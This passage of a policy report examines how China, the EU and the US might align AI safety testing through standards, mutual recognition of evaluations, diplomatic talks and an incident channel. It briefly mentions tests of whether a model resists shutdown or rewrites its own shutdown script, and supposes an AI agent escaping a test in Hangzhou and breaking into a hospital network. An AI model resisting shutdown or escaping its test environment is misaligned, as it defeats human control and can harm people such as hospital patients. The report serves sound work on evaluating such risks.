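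None of this reuse requires the EU to recognise a Chinese institution. The provider has to demonstrate compliance and can submit whatever evidence it has. The AI Office can read a Chinese test report, ask for the model's original answers and have an expert repeat part of the test. This gives an individual company much of the benefit of formal recognition, but the Office has to repeat the work for each new company.

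A European developer that entered the Chinese market would save less. Chinese officials test each public chatbot themselves, and the developer would have to write question banks on subjects that its EU model report does not cover.

### Standards as a technical route

International standards are the most developed technical route to compatible rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, in which China and many European countries take part. Its standards include definitions of AI terms, guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, so companies in Guangzhou and Munich can be audited against the same text.

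An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but the standard doesn't limit how much a model may help an attacker. Certification isn't enough for the AI Act either, because the standard is built around the organisation's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies have therefore been writing a separate quality management standard for high-risk systems.

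The division of work between Chinese standards committees is also an obstacle. TC260 writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, but its traditional counterpart at ISO and IEC is the subcommittee on information security. A different Chinese committee, on information technology, handles China's work with SC 42, the subcommittee on AI. An idea from the framework therefore has to pass between committees before China can propose it as an international AI standard.

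Harmonised European standards would have more legal effect, because a provider that meets one is presumed to conform with the AI Act requirements it covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request, and China has no vote in either. However, Chinese companies with European subsidiaries can take part through national standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones. A test method that China helped write at ISO could therefore, in principle, give providers a presumption of conformity in the EU. This would take years, and the first standards the Commission requested under the Act cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

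TC260's AI safety working group, WG9, is the newest route to making the rules work together. Concordia AI reports that at WG9's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, the chair, Zhou Bowen, called for work to anticipate frontier risks and for stronger international cooperation, including exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results. As director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou is better placed than most people in China to turn frontier tests into a national standard.

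WG9's immediate work is more domestic. The priorities TC260 published on 4 April were the grading of AI applications, a way to assess the maturity of an organisation's AI security, human-like services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. None is about recognition, and none is specifically a test for dangerous capabilities. Standards on agents could still help foreigners. China was already drafting an industry standard on securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools that began at the American company Anthropic. Developers in both countries use the protocol, so they face many of the same faults in it.

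Recognition would require evidence that two laboratories get the same result from the same model. Suppose one in Shanghai and one in Paris each draw 200 questions at random from a shared bank. The model gives dangerous answers to 62% of them in Shanghai and 70% in Paris. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.66 × 0.34 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

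The gap of 8 points is 1.7 times the standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance. If each laboratory had used 1,000 questions and found the same gap, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. In that case, one laboratory might have allowed the model more attempts, given it different instructions or graded the answers more strictly. The laboratories would have to find the cause before any regulator could treat their results as interchangeable.

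Laboratories that test food or electrical goods routinely make such comparisons. Chinese and European accreditation bodies also belong to an international arrangement under which they accept each other's judgement that a laboratory is competent. This gives China and the EU part of what they would need to recognise each other's tests of frontier models. But a laboratory earns accreditation for carrying out a defined method, and there is not yet an agreed method for frontier tests, such as whether a model would resist shutdown.

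### Diplomatic bodies and talks

China and the G7 have each gathered partners around their own process. Japan set up the Hiroshima process's Friends Group of partner countries in May 2024 with 49 members, most of them already close to the G7 or the OECD, and China was not among them. A Chinese company could still publish answers to the OECD's questions on its own website, which would let readers compare it with OpenAI or Google without any diplomatic agreement.

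The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which TC260 named in version 3.0, has a different membership. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories the article names besides China are Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, none of which belongs to the G7 or the EU. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. By then there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

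The organisation's early work seems more likely to concern development than test methods. President Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026), and Cheung and Wang describe its aim as closing the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. It could still spread Chinese standards if its members adopted TC260's risk grades along with Chinese models. Companies that sell in those countries would then have to learn the grades. This would make members' rules more alike without bringing China's rules closer to the EU's.

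Both groups meet at the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved 40 members of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of AI's risks and benefits. Two are Chinese: Song Haitao, who has worked on national standards for robots, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. The panel was due to present its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Concordia AI notes that both Chinese members focus more on applying AI, helping countries build capacity, and institutions.

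A scientific panel can help with vocabulary, because its members must agree on what the evidence shows before writing a report. It can't make a regulator accept a test. The United States opposed the panel from the start, saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". A UN-centred framework for frontier risks faces the same objection. AI Safety in China reports that an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, proposed such a framework.

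China's AI Safety and Development Association is a more practical partner for testers. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Concordia AI says they framed it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. Those institutes and the EU's AI Office formed an international network in November 2024, without China. The network's members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The association could join one of these exercises without joining the network.

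Direct contact between the EU and China is more limited. The two sides discussed AI at their High-Level Digital Dialogue in Beijing in September 2023. European standards bodies also keep an expert in China. The expert's office, SESEC, reports on TC260's work and has circulated version 1.0 of China's framework in English. This helps European companies understand Chinese rules but involves no negotiation. Researchers meet more often. In early 2026, Concordia AI co-hosted an unofficial workshop on AI crises alongside the Munich Security Conference, with partners from Tsinghua University, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. It also helped organise one in Paris on managing the risks of open-weight models.

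The China–US dialogue moved fastest in 2026. After President Trump visited China in May, the two governments agreed to start talks on AI, which could end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September they agreed to hold the next round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

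On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest that either government has come to discussing shared methods. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent stressed a different subject, their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a wider agreement, but "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from common tests to a statement of good intentions. The leaders are due to meet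 again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even a successful China–US deal on testing wouldn't bind the EU. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* similarly notes that the China–US talks are so far separate from the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. But if the two countries agreed on a test, the EU's AI Office would have good reason to look at it, since most of the models it supervises come from China and the US.

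### What stands in the way

Export controls hinder cooperation directly as well as by worsening relations. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A Chinese laboratory without enough computing power can't run long tests on the largest models. The United States has also put some Chinese developers, including Z.AI, on a trade blacklist, so an American evaluator might need a licence to send non-public test software to Z.AI.

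China's draft export controls create the same problem in the other direction. They would cover technology for generating malware, and a good test of a model's hacking ability may contain such technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and government. Few developers would offer those models in Europe anyway. It is unclear whether the controls would stop an evaluator in Paris from inspecting the internals of an ordinary commercial model.

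Neither set of controls restricts public material much. The Chinese proposals exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Evaluators can therefore exchange published tests and run them on open-weight models from any country.

Secrecy about dangerous capabilities is harder to overcome. A convincing test for biological weapons contains questions and answers that would help someone make such a weapon. Sending it to another government also reveals which steps the sender's experts consider most difficult. A cyberattack test may use a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet. Laboratories could agree on a procedure and a level of difficulty and each write their own questions, but none could be sure that the others' questions were as hard as agreed.

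Each side also has grounds to distrust the other's testers. WG9's vice-chairs include officials from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western security researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security. A European company would hesitate to give either institution an unreleased model. A Chinese company would feel the same about American and British testers, who work closely with their countries' security agencies.

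Content rules make it harder for countries to recognize each other's safety tests, because they make it unclear what the tests measure. Accepting a Chinese "safety" result could mean accepting a test of political obedience. American testing also mixes security with political content. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it measured both how easily attackers could hijack them and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The second measure may be useful to American buyers, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as part of a neutral safety test.

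### The case for narrow cooperation

The two sides can avoid much of this by choosing their subject carefully. Loss of control looks the most suitable of the shared frontier risks. A test of whether a model rewrites its own shutdown script contains nothing that would help a terrorist and has no political content. Both TC260 and the EU Code already describe the behaviour. A laboratory in Shanghai and another in Europe could run the test on the same open-weight model, publish both results and argue about the difference. Neither would have to trust the other, because anyone could download the model and repeat the work. They would need to keep some versions of the test private, since models can learn public ones.

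Cooperation on weapons risks would be more limited. The two sides could compare how well safeguards resist attempts to get around them, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous questions. They could also share warnings, for example that a particular way of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. They would probably have to wait to exchange full results on biology.

The incident channel requires the least agreement. If an AI agent under test in Hangzhou escaped and broke into a hospital network in Ohio, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the Chinese state. If Beijing told them within hours which company's agent it was and how to block it, that would help the hospital and might prevent retaliation. The reporting government has to admit a failure, but it doesn't have to reveal how the model works. The two governments also need to agree on which failures are serious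 enough to report.

Events in 2026 give some support to the view that such work can continue alongside rivalry. The US kept chip controls out of its proposal for the channel (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and the two governments agreed on it within a week. The new chip restrictions in November didn't prevent the agreement on military decisions. But agreeing to a channel is easy, and its value will be clear only when one government uses it to report something embarrassing.

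McGuire is more sceptical, arguing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The advocates of cooperation also want narrow talks, but they and McGuire disagree about whether chip controls make China more or less willing to take safety seriously.

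Pressure could backfire because TC260's text lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI anquan. Chinese negotiators can therefore present lifting the controls as a safety measure and ask for it in return for anything else. McGuire's approach would deny them that trade. It also relies on the United States keeping its lead, and Bessent has said the Americans can hold these talks because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East sees this as a weak foundation, since support for the talks in Washington could fade if the lead shrank. Shared tests on public models would depend less on that support, because researchers could continue them without either government's permission.
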